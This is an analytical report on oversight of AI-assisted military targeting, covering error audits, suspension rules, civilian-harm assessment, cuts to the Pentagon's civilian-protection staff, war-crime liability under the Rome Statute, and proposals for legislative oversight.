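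The work can begin during the campaign. Examining eight cases a day for 38 days produces a sample of about 300, and finding an error in the first week can prevent later ones.

Auditors need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error. The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a careful officer may lawfully approve a strike and still be wrong about the target. An audit should therefore record separately whether the evidence justified the decision and whether the target was what the file described. A commander who sees only the second result will miss cases where an officer recklessly approved a building unseen and happened to be right.

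These calculations assume that auditors can recognise errors. If they check a school against the same outdated label that misled the targeting staff, they will mark the case as sound, and a sample of 3,000 would be no better than one of 60. If they recognise only half of the errors, then even after a clean sample of 300, up to 2% of decisions could be wrong, or 260 strikes.

The force can test its auditors as it tests its reviewers, by slipping 20 files with known errors into the sample. If the auditors catch 16, they are recognising about 80% of errors, and the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to 1.25%, or about 160 strikes. Twenty files give only a rough estimate. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because their designers can include only mistakes they can imagine. Auditors will find mistakes that nobody imagined only if they have evidence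 the targeting staff lacked, such as new imagery or a witness's account.

### When to suspend a system

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the Pentagon for speeding up the process of turning data into strikes without a rule for responding to grave civilian harm. He wants the rule to require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. A force can write the pause and the audit into its orders before an operation, when nobody is yet defending a particular strike.

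Some events should trigger a suspension by themselves, such as a strike on a protected place that the software had nominated as a target, the discovery that a unit is running an unapproved version, or a large number of decisions without records. Without the last trigger, a unit could avoid a bad audit by keeping poor records.

Other triggers depend on error rates, so chance can suspend a sound system or leave a failing one in use. Suppose testers approved a system with a 1% error rate and auditors examine 100 random cases a week, expecting about one error. If the rule suspends the system at four errors in a week, a system that still performs as approved will trigger it in about 2% of weeks. A system whose error rate has risen to 5% will trigger it in about 74% of weeks, and the chance that it does so within two weeks is about 93%. A lower threshold would catch a failing system sooner but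 would also suspend a sound one more often.

The suspension should cover whatever the error affects. If the software has begun to nominate bakeries as ammunition stores, the commander can stop it from proposing ammunition stores in towns and keep using it to find radars. The staff should also withdraw every pending nomination that relies on the same sign, since those strikes can still be stopped.

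Suspending a tool has drawbacks, especially for troops who depend on it to find the artillery firing at them. An enemy who knew the rule might also stage an incident to trigger a suspension. But a suspension stops only the software's nominations, so staff may still attack targets they have verified by other means. The commander can limit the first pause to a day or two while investigators establish whether the report is credible. The chief auditor should be able to impose the pause, and only a more senior commander who gives written reasons should be able to end it early.

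### Finding out what a strike did

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek on 26 November 2026 that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He argues that a force that never checks doesn't learn from its mistakes.

His ranking of the risks is open to dispute, because an assessment comes too late for the people whom the strike killed. In a campaign that hits 1,000 targets on its first day, an assessment of one strike also comes too late to correct the other 999. But he is right that the earlier checks cannot replace it, because analysts, lawyers and commanders may all have worked from the same false assumption, while investigators find new evidence in the ruins. Auditors also need that evidence, because they may be unable to recognise an error without it.

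An assessment usually begins with a report of harm from a crew, a local official, a journalist, an aid group or a relative. Investigators check whether their own forces struck that place at that time. They compare images from before and after, examine weapon fragments, speak to witnesses, and look at hospital and burial records. Then they estimate how many civilians died and try to find out why. After the warehouse strike, for example, the imagery showed a collapsed wall, but the staff learned that a nurse had died only from the local official's report. They can use that finding to correct the blast estimate for similar buildings.

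Aerial footage is convenient but undercounts the dead. It doesn't show people under roofs or rubble, the aircraft may leave within minutes, and some of the wounded die later in hospitals. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, recounts how a building in the Iraqi city of Mosul collapsed during an American operation in March 2017, killing more than 100 people sheltering inside. The concrete rubble would have hidden their bodies from a camera overhead.

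The mistake that led to a strike can also distort the count of civilian deaths. Lewis analysed more than 1,000 incidents in which civilians were killed. According to his summary, quoted in Slashdot's *Killer Robots Reconsidered*, military personnel either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook them for combatants. A crew that did not know a family was in a house has no reason to search the video for them, and a crew that mistook farmers for fighters will report the dead as fighters.

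Investigating a random sample of strikes on the ground helps correct the estimated death toll for all of them. Suppose analysts forecast two civilian deaths for each of 200 strikes, or 400 in total, but aerial footage shows only 100, so the forecasts seem too high. Investigators then visit 20 of the sites, chosen at random, and find 60 civilian deaths where the footage had shown 10. If the other sites are similar, the 200 strikes killed about 600 civilians, 50% more than forecast.

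Visiting the site of a strike is often impossible during a war, and always difficult in enemy-held territory. Investigators can still telephone witnesses, compare local death notices, and work with organisations that have people there. These sources contain errors and sometimes propaganda, so investigators have to check them, but ignoring them would make the count of deaths too low.

### The American civilian-harm programme

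The United States had begun to build a permanent staff for this work. In 2018, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian casualties. In August 2022, after press reports on mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. It issued the policy in December 2023. Another law requires it to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which conducts training and research.

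About 200 people worked on the programme, according to ProPublica. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people by the end of 2024. At the regional commands, some staff mapped where civilians lived and which services they depended on, helped maintain no-strike lists and suggested smaller weapons. Some acted as a red team, which challenges a plan's assumptions. Others worked in assessment cells that received and examined reports of harm and looked for patterns.

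The programme was incomplete even before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly carried out seven of the eleven objectives and partly carried out the other four. Slow hiring and weak direction from the steering committee had caused delays. By the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025, the Pentagon had not fully met any objective.

By then officials had dismantled much of the programme. Soon after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping one small central office, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut to save what they could, and two asked instead to keep the full programme, according to ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would raise the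 risk of misidentifying targets.

Hegseth went further than the option most of them had chosen. By the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, which is consistent with the cut of about 90% that former staff have described. The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Central Command, which had asked to keep 16 people and said it needed at least nine, was left with one.

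Capacity may have fallen somewhat less than headcount. ProPublica reports that Central Command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, and NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites an official who said that commands were paying for analysts from their own budgets. But the workload had also grown greatly. If 1% of 13,000 strikes led to a report of civilian harm and each report took 20 hours to assess, the work would take one person 65 weeks, or sixteen people about four weeks.

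The Pentagon has given several reasons for the cuts. In a February 2025 memo, the acting secretary of the Army called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. Other critics argue that the laws of war and targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Hegseth has made "lethality" his priority and promised an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Officials told ProPublica that he considered the focus on civilian security "woke".

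The redundancy argument has some force for planning, since target developers and lawyers already have to look for civilians. It is much weaker for assessment, because Article 57 does not make anyone responsible for checking whether past forecasts were right. The fear that oversight would inhibit commanders is reasonable in principle, but none of them asked Hegseth to end the programme, and Central Command's leaders wrote that it "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

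The effect on assessment showed in May 2026, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether his staff had examined published reports of almost 40 attacks on Iranian schools and hospitals. Just Security reports that they had not, although department policy required them to. Five days later, Cooper told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the reports, and that only the attack in Minab matched an American strike.

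He may be right about some of them, since Israel was also bombing Iran and a staff can check dates and coordinates against its strike log in a weekend. But it cannot interview witnesses to 40 strikes in that time. Checking the log could miss harm if a recorded location is wrong or if a blast damaged a clinic next to the intended target.

Cooper had also said that the United States had no means to corroborate the reports, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon stopped funding a platform it was developing for civilian-harm data, which was due to start operating on 1 October 2025. Turse reports that the centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Software could help by sorting reports and matching them with strikes, but without good records of past harm it would have little to match, and nobody could check its conclusions against earlier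 cases.

The official count of civilian deaths should therefore be read as a minimum. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes people killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). An official familiar with the annual report to Congress told The Intercept (2026) that it was a "total whitewash". The public evidence does not show how many deaths the cuts caused, because the number of strikes rose at the same time. A staff with the missing data platform might have been able to separate the two effects.

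Officials also disagree about whether the Pentagon is still obeying the law. The DoD Inspector General warned that it may not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires, and recommended a plan to restore compliance. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said no plan was needed because the department had appointed the responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. The Inspector General replied that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and the centre to carry out specific tasks. The Inspector General's reading is stronger, because under Colby's the department could satisfy the law by appointing an official and staffing a centre even if neither did the required work.

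In April 2026 Colby nevertheless recommended partly reviving the programme, with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Every regional command could rebuild a team, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. In late August the Pentagon was still considering the plan. Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal year 2026, compared with an earlier Pentagon estimate of $72.8 million, and Just Security found no dedicated funding in the 2027 request. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded.

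*Autonomous military targeting* (2026), by Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence, similarly criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. As a NATO member, Britain has committed to making military AI traceable. If Overton is right, British auditors might be able to trace how software produced a recommendation but have no record of whom the strike killed. They could calculate rejection rates and review times, but they could not compare forecast harm with actual harm or check whether a high-confidence nomination had been correct.

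## Responsibility for unlawful attacks

When investigators find that a strike killed civilians by mistake, the state may owe reparation. The people who planned or approved the attack may be guilty of a war crime, and their commander may be guilty of failing to prevent it. Staff at the company that supplied the software may have helped to commit the crime. Each form of responsibility has its own elements, and AI makes some of them harder to prove.

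### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this rule in 2001. West (2024) explains in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that armed forces are part of the state, so their acts count as the state's own even when troops exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, give appropriate guarantees against repetition and make full reparation.

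AI hardly affects whether a strike can be attributed to a state. A government cannot disown a strike because its software behaved unpredictably, since it accepted that risk when it deployed the system. Proving that the strike broke the law is harder. The duty to verify targets requires only feasible checks, so a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful, and a claimant has to show that the force skipped a check it could have made. With software, that check may be a test that engineers should have run a year before the strike, and the state holds the testing records.

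### The people who plan or approve an attack

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other grave international crimes. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, sets out the elements of individual guilt in detail. For the crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects, a prosecutor must prove that the accused directed the attack with intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge.

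AI makes the mental element of a war crime harder to prove. An officer who bombs a bakery, sincerely believing it is an ammunition store, has not intentionally attacked a civilian object. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) see the issue as whether relying on the faulty software was a reasonable mistake. The text of Article 32 is more lenient because it does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Carelessness still matters as evidence, since a court is less likely to believe an officer who had no grounds for the claimed belief. But an officer who saw "ammunition store, 86%" on the screen can cite that as grounds.

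In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026), the legal scholar Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that gross failures can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny that they intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Her conclusion seems too strong for the public evidence. If the staff believed the old label, they did not mean to hit a school. Proof that somebody doubted this site's label and went ahead anyway would make her argument much stronger.

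When a military uses AI to find a target, there may still be evidence of what its commanders knew. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to estimate where a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, was from his intercepted calls. Scharf and Bazzy recount that commanders approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commanders knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The warnings would be evidence of what they expected, regardless of how the military had found Biari.

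### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if a prosecutor can prove four things:

- Forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- They did so as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
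- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to report it for investigation.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda instead required that a superior had reason to know, meaning the superior had some information that pointed to the crimes. If soldiers are killing prisoners, a commander who leaves a report about it unread has reason to know. One who never arranged for reports has no such information, but should have known if a competent commander in the same position would have asked for them.

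Civilian superiors are harder to convict than military commanders, because prosecutors must prove that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This standard would apply to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, because the ICC's 2024 arrest warrants allege that they are responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the case could let the court examine AI-enabled targeting, though many uncertainties remain.

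A negligence standard seems well suited to AI because it could cover a commander who never asked how often the software was wrong. Scharf and Bazzy therefore propose treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to ensure it was properly designed and tested, intervene when it went wrong, and discipline the people at fault. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders of the system.

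Article 28 is hard to apply to AI because it makes a superior answer for another person's crime. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), an article on autonomous weapons, points out that courts look for a relationship between people, shown by powers such as giving orders, promoting and disciplining. Commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict it to an area, but they can do that with any weapon, and nobody can deter a weapon by threatening to punish it. The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and an error by software does not qualify because software has no intent.

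When a decision-support system nominates a target, the officer who approves it is the commander's human subordinate. But if that officer made an honest mistake, there is still no crime for which the commander can be held responsible. The underlying crime is therefore the element of command responsibility that AI makes hardest to prove. The commander's knowledge is also difficult to prove because commanders often lack technical expertise, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes about autonomous weapons.

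Scharf and Bazzy believe courts could adopt their proposal without a new treaty. Spadaro's reading fits the text better, because Article 28 refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and Article 22 requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. Article 28 still applies when people use the software to commit crimes. If officers trying to meet a quota approved names they knew belonged to civilians, a commander who should have noticed could be guilty.

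### Suppliers

The ICC can try only individuals, so it can try a software company's engineers and executives but not the company itself. A prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed or attempted a crime. Under Article 25, people who assist the crime, for instance by providing the means, are guilty if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. People who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose are guilty if they aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime.

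Purpose is hard to prove because most suppliers want to sell software, not to kill civilians. Scharf and Bazzy rely instead on knowledge, citing the ICC's 2014 conviction of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. The court found him guilty as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had provided weapons but had not directly carried out the crimes. Scharf and Bazzy argue that developers and procurement officers who knowingly contribute to a high-risk targeting system could be similarly liable.

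The comparison works if an engineer keeps supporting a unit they know is using the software to kill civilians, but not if the unit is trying to hit lawful targets and the software is bad. Knowing that a product makes errors is different from knowing that its users intend a crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) similarly concludes that programmers and manufacturers of autonomous weapons are directly responsible only if they wilfully contributed to the crime.

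Several teams may have built an AI system, each understanding only part of it, which makes one engineer's contribution difficult to trace. But an AI supplier often knows more about how its product is used than a rifle manufacturer does. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many products will need constant monitoring and updates during use, and that some armed forces will depend on the supplier's advice. An engineer who receives error reports every week would find it hard to deny knowing about the system's faults.

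The debate about suppliers' complicity intensified in 2026. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) asks who is responsible when privately designed systems shape the use of force before it reaches the battlefield. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (October 2026) considers whether providers of targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) warns that states may trust suppliers too much to deliver lawful systems. Supplier liability could make this worse if armed forces saw it as a reason to check systems less themselves.

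### A bakery mistaken for an ammunition store

Suppose software wrongly nominates a town bakery with night deliveries as an ammunition store, and the strike kills six people. The reviewing officer spent 15 minutes on the file, saw trucks unloading crates in a recent image, did not find the building on the no-strike list and approved the target in good faith. The commander had read the test results and kept the software within the tested conditions. The supplier had disclosed everything it knew.

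The strike is attributable to the state. If the force could have checked a business directory in a few minutes and did not, the state probably breached its duty to verify the target, even though nobody committed a crime. If the force did everything feasible, there was no breach, and any payment to the families would be voluntary.

The officer is not guilty, because the honest mistake negates intent. The commander made the same mistake, so is not guilty either, and is not responsible for a subordinate's crime because no subordinate committed one. Since there was no crime, the supplier's staff did not assist one.

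Now change one fact. Two weeks before the strike, auditors warned the commander in writing that 12 of 40 ammunition stores nominated in towns had turned out to be bakeries or shops. The commander ignored the warning and told nobody. The likely results are:

| Who might be responsible | Approved in good faith | Commander ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Only if the force skipped a feasible check | Almost certainly |
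| The approving officer | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The commander, for a subordinate's crime | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The commander, for the commander's own conduct | Not guilty | Depends on whether recklessness is enough |
| The supplier's staff | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The case against the state becomes much stronger, because the force knew of the error and could have stopped these nominations or ordered a closer look at each. The officer's position does not change, since nobody passed the warning on to the officer.

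The warning does not make the commander guilty under Article 28, because it proves that the commander knew the software was nominating bakeries as targets, but not that subordinates were committing crimes. If the commander had shared the warning and officers had kept approving targets without caring whether they were bakeries, a court might find that the officers had committed a crime, and Article 28 could then apply.

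It is harder to decide whether the commander is guilty. At an error rate of 30%, any one nomination is more likely to be right than wrong. But if reviewers catch none of the errors, the chance that at least one of ten strikes hits a civilian building is about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew such strikes would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander expected this building to hold ammunition.

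The defence would probably win at the ICC, whose judges have generally read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty. Bo (2025) also notes, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. A court that accepts recklessness could convict. Military law may also punish the commander for neglect of duty, a lesser offence that is easier to prove.

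The supplier's staff would not be guilty of a war crime even if they had read the audit, because the force did not intend to attack civilians. If the staff had concealed errors from the force, they or their company might face claims under national law.

### Whether AI opens an accountability gap

In the good-faith version of the case, six people are dead, nobody is guilty and the state may owe nothing. Critics call this kind of result an accountability gap. They argue that AI spreads control among data labellers, programmers, testers and officers, so each can blame somebody else and none has the intent that the law requires. Bo reported in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for war crimes involving AI-enabled targeting.

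The concern is greatest for autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone approving the target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) that current international proposals fail to close the gap. In one case he cites, a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

West replies that there is no gap in responsibility, because the state remains responsible even when no individual is guilty. This is a good answer to the argument that software can leave nobody responsible. But someone still has to prove a breach and pursue a claim, and reparations paid by the state do not punish a commander who ignored a warning. West also excuses individuals when an unforeseeable software error causes the harm, but few false positives are unforeseeable once testers have measured how often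 they occur. A commander who has seen the error rate can predict that the software will wrongly flag some bakeries, even without knowing which ones.

Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar Bo is answering, argues that the gap matters only if it is larger than the one left by human soldiers' mistakes. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, is not a war criminal either. Filler similarly thinks that AI continues a long trend of distancing people from the harm they cause but does not change the moral structure of responsibility.

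Heller is largely right that the gap is old. If an informant had named the bakery and the officer had believed it, the legal results would have been the same. Bo accepts that such a gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Like Woodcock and Dorsey, she objects to comparing human errors with machine errors, and she adds that few statistics exist on human targeting mistakes.

AI can widen the existing gap in responsibility by repeating one mistake. One misleading indicator of a target may lead to fifty mistaken strikes, each approved in good faith by a different officer. A court that looked at the strikes separately could find that each was an innocent mistake. The commander or engineer with the error figures is best placed to see the pattern, but under the Rome Statute neither is guilty merely for failing to act on it.

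Software also makes some failures easier to prove, because testers can measure its error rate and investigators can use decision records to show who saw the results. Bo expects criminal cases to focus increasingly on failures to supervise and on whether the risk was foreseeable. She also warns against blaming whoever is closest to the machine. In some aviation accidents, pilots were still held responsible even though automation had taken over much of the flying. Courts could likewise blame an officer who had twenty seconds for each target and overlook the people who set that pace.

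Some lawyers would solve the problem with strict liability, meaning conviction without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject this because it would remove the moral element from very serious crimes. Strict liability would also require a new treaty and changes to the Rome Statute. States are currently reluctant to accept new limits, and negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

### The standard of "appropriate care"

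Another reply to the gap argument is that existing duties of care are enough if governments enforce them. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed in 2023, calls on states to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. It also asks that defence personnel be able to audit these systems. The declaration is not legally binding and does not define "appropriate care", which is not an established term in IHL or international criminal law.

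West, writing to support Canada's leadership of the declaration's working group on accountability, interprets it as a duty to make conscious decisions that fit the context. Commanders and operators should base them on how the system works, their training, the target and its surroundings, and the law. Before relying on AI for targeting, a commander should know:

- how many people or objects in the area are of doubtful status;
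- how well the system distinguishes civilians from lawful targets;
- how often someone updates its data, and how it weighs old information against new;
- how far its designers made it err on the side of not attacking;
- whether it can leave out targets that the rules of engagement forbid.

In the good-faith version of the bakery case, a commander who knew these things probably exercised appropriate care, but the commander who ignored the audit did not. West argues that a commander who fails to take such care is liable if a war crime follows. But a lack of care does not turn an honest mistake into a war crime, so the standard does not close the gap in criminal responsibility. It is more useful for judging whether the state did everything feasible and whether a commander neglected a duty.

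The standard also needs operational detail. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical case in which an ally's AI model recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise it, and the lawyer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, because published Australian doctrine does not specify which standard applies to such a recommendation.

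The article suggests a script for the lawyer that includes asking whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target is lawful, and where the data behind the recommendation came from. It also proposes that a second authority approve riskier strikes. Rules this specific are easier to enforce than a requirement of "appropriate care", because an investigator can establish whether the lawyer asked the questions.

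A state could go further and make it an offence under military law for a commander to keep using a targeting system after an audit warning without responding to the warning in writing. A military court could then convict the commander in the bakery case without deciding whether the commander intended to attack civilians.

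## Oversight from outside the chain of command

Most of the checks described so far share a weakness because the armed force runs them on itself. For example, a military court can convict a commander of ignoring an audit warning only if the force ran the audit, kept the warning and chose to prosecute.

Internal checks are necessary because insiders have access to classified information and can stop a strike before it happens. But the people in charge can weaken these checks or hide their results. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff and its unpublished findings on the Minab school are recent examples. This can happen without bad faith, since a commander in the middle of a campaign would rather have analysts work on the next targets than review past mistakes, and a file that would embarrass the force may also contain intelligence it has good reason to protect.

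Outsiders have different incentives, but they see less, and only some of them can force anyone to act:

| Outsider | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Budgets, testimony, some classified briefings | New laws and conditions on spending; documents and witnesses, if a majority agrees |
| Public auditors | Internal files and staff across many programs | Some access to records, but usually not changes |
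| Courts | Evidence from the parties, and whatever a judge orders them to disclose | Disclosure, compensation or a halt, if they accept the case |
| Suppliers | Their own software, error reports, sometimes usage data | Nothing, though they can refuse to sell |
| Journalists and aid groups | Witnesses, satellite images, leaked documents | Nothing |

American courts seldom use these powers over targeting. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court in *El-Shifa v. United States* treated the justification for the strike as a political question that judges should not decide. A lawsuit can still reveal facts, as when the government acknowledged in court that it had used Grok in the Iran war. But a general rule for targeting software would have to come mainly from Congress.

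### What the Senate committee's rules would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defense bill on 10 June 2026, approving it by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The bill includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, based largely on a proposal by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons that the Republican majority accepted.

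Like Directive 3000.09, the framework calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it also specifies part of what that means. As the Arms Control Association summarises the text, systems would need:

- supervision by human operators, who can intervene or stop the system;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic used to select targets;
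- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The bill would also write the directive's senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it by revising its own policy. It would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

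The record-keeping requirement is the most useful of these for decision-support software. Investigators could find out which data led a system to nominate a bakery as a target, and the repository could show that three other units had reported the same mistake. Whether Maven would have to comply depends on how the final law defines the systems it covers. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the attention from Congress but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

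Enforcement is another weak point. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and the office was already overseeing only a fraction of fast-tracked weapons.

The committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. He and Tom Cotton, a Republican, also proposed a study of whether AI is eroding essential military skills. That study could matter for oversight, because an officer who has never assessed a target without software may not notice when the software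 is wrong.

The House was more deferential and told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill that the full House had passed with one still at the committee stage in the Senate in mid-October. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill on 23 July.

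A final version of the bill appeared on 8 December. According to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026), it runs to 4,110 pages, and the two chambers still disagreed about how to pass it. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding measure. As of 8 December it was not law, so the committee's June framework was not binding, and negotiators may have weakened or removed parts of it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year since 1961, so some defense bill will probably become law, but we can't infer from that record which AI provisions it will contain.

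### The demand for the Minab findings

Congress can also investigate a particular strike. On 13 July 2026, more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Gillibrand, gave the administration a week to disclose the findings on the Minab school. According to Stewart and Ali, the senators asked the military to finish its investigation, brief Congress and publish an unclassified account. The senators also wanted a plan of specific changes to prevent another such strike.

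A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. Admiral Cooper had told Congress in May that it was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. That may explain a delay, but not why the Pentagon could not publish a partial account that included, for example, when someone had last checked the database entry.

The letter had no legal force. Its signatories belonged to the minority party, and the majority normally controls subpoenas and the committee agenda. This kind of oversight is therefore weakest when the president's party controls Congress, however serious the strike. A law could avoid this problem by requiring, for example, an unclassified summary within 120 days of any strike believed to have killed more than ten civilians. The Pentagon could ask for an extension but would have to give reasons.

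### A proposal for notifying legislatures

Lawmakers asked about Minab because journalists had reported it, but they can't ask about an operation they have never heard of. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a duty to notify a legislature within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous systems.

The proposed duty covers cyber operations. It arises when a state authorises a system that can start offensive operations without a person approving each one in real time, if those operations could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools are exempt, so that the duty doesn't discourage states from protecting their own networks.

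The notice would go to a committee with a legal right to see classified material. It would confirm that the state has established which unit deployed the system and which commander is responsible, and that someone carried out a proportionality assessment. It would also identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects. The military would keep the underlying intelligence, and the committee would publish a redacted summary.

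A ministry could satisfy such a rule with a form letter, so Malik and colleagues want the committee to question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the system. A written assurance is easy to invent, but several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning about what they examined and which factors they weighed. If the government failed to notify, a separate reporting duty would apply.

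This design is plausible but untested. Political scientists distinguish "police-patrol" oversight, in which legislators go looking for problems, from "fire-alarm" oversight, in which they wait for complaints. Legislators tend to prefer alarms because patrols take more work. The notice would act as an alarm, but questioning the staff would still be a patrol, and a busy committee might skip it.

The larger obstacle is that most existing committees could not lawfully receive the notice. Malik and colleagues compared six:

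| Country and body | Right to classified material | Obstacle to a notice about one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is not ongoing |
| United States: intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but many military operations fall outside that procedure |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no right to operational briefings |
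| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Partial, since the government can refuse | It oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law withholds ongoing operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, including proposed ones |

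The laws that let several of these committees see secrets also keep particular operations from them. Malik and colleagues see this as a bargain in which governments gave lawmakers access in return for a promise not to second-guess operations under way. They conclude that at most one of the six arrangements, the American one, allows such a notice today. They base this on their own reading of the statutes and acknowledge that specialists might read the German rules differently.

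Even the American system of oversight has a large gap. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, mainly those to kill or capture specific individuals. For cyber operations, it only has to brief them every quarter, and it need not disclose in those briefings when anyone authorised a particular autonomous system. Congress could close this gap by amending the briefing law to require a report on each deployment.

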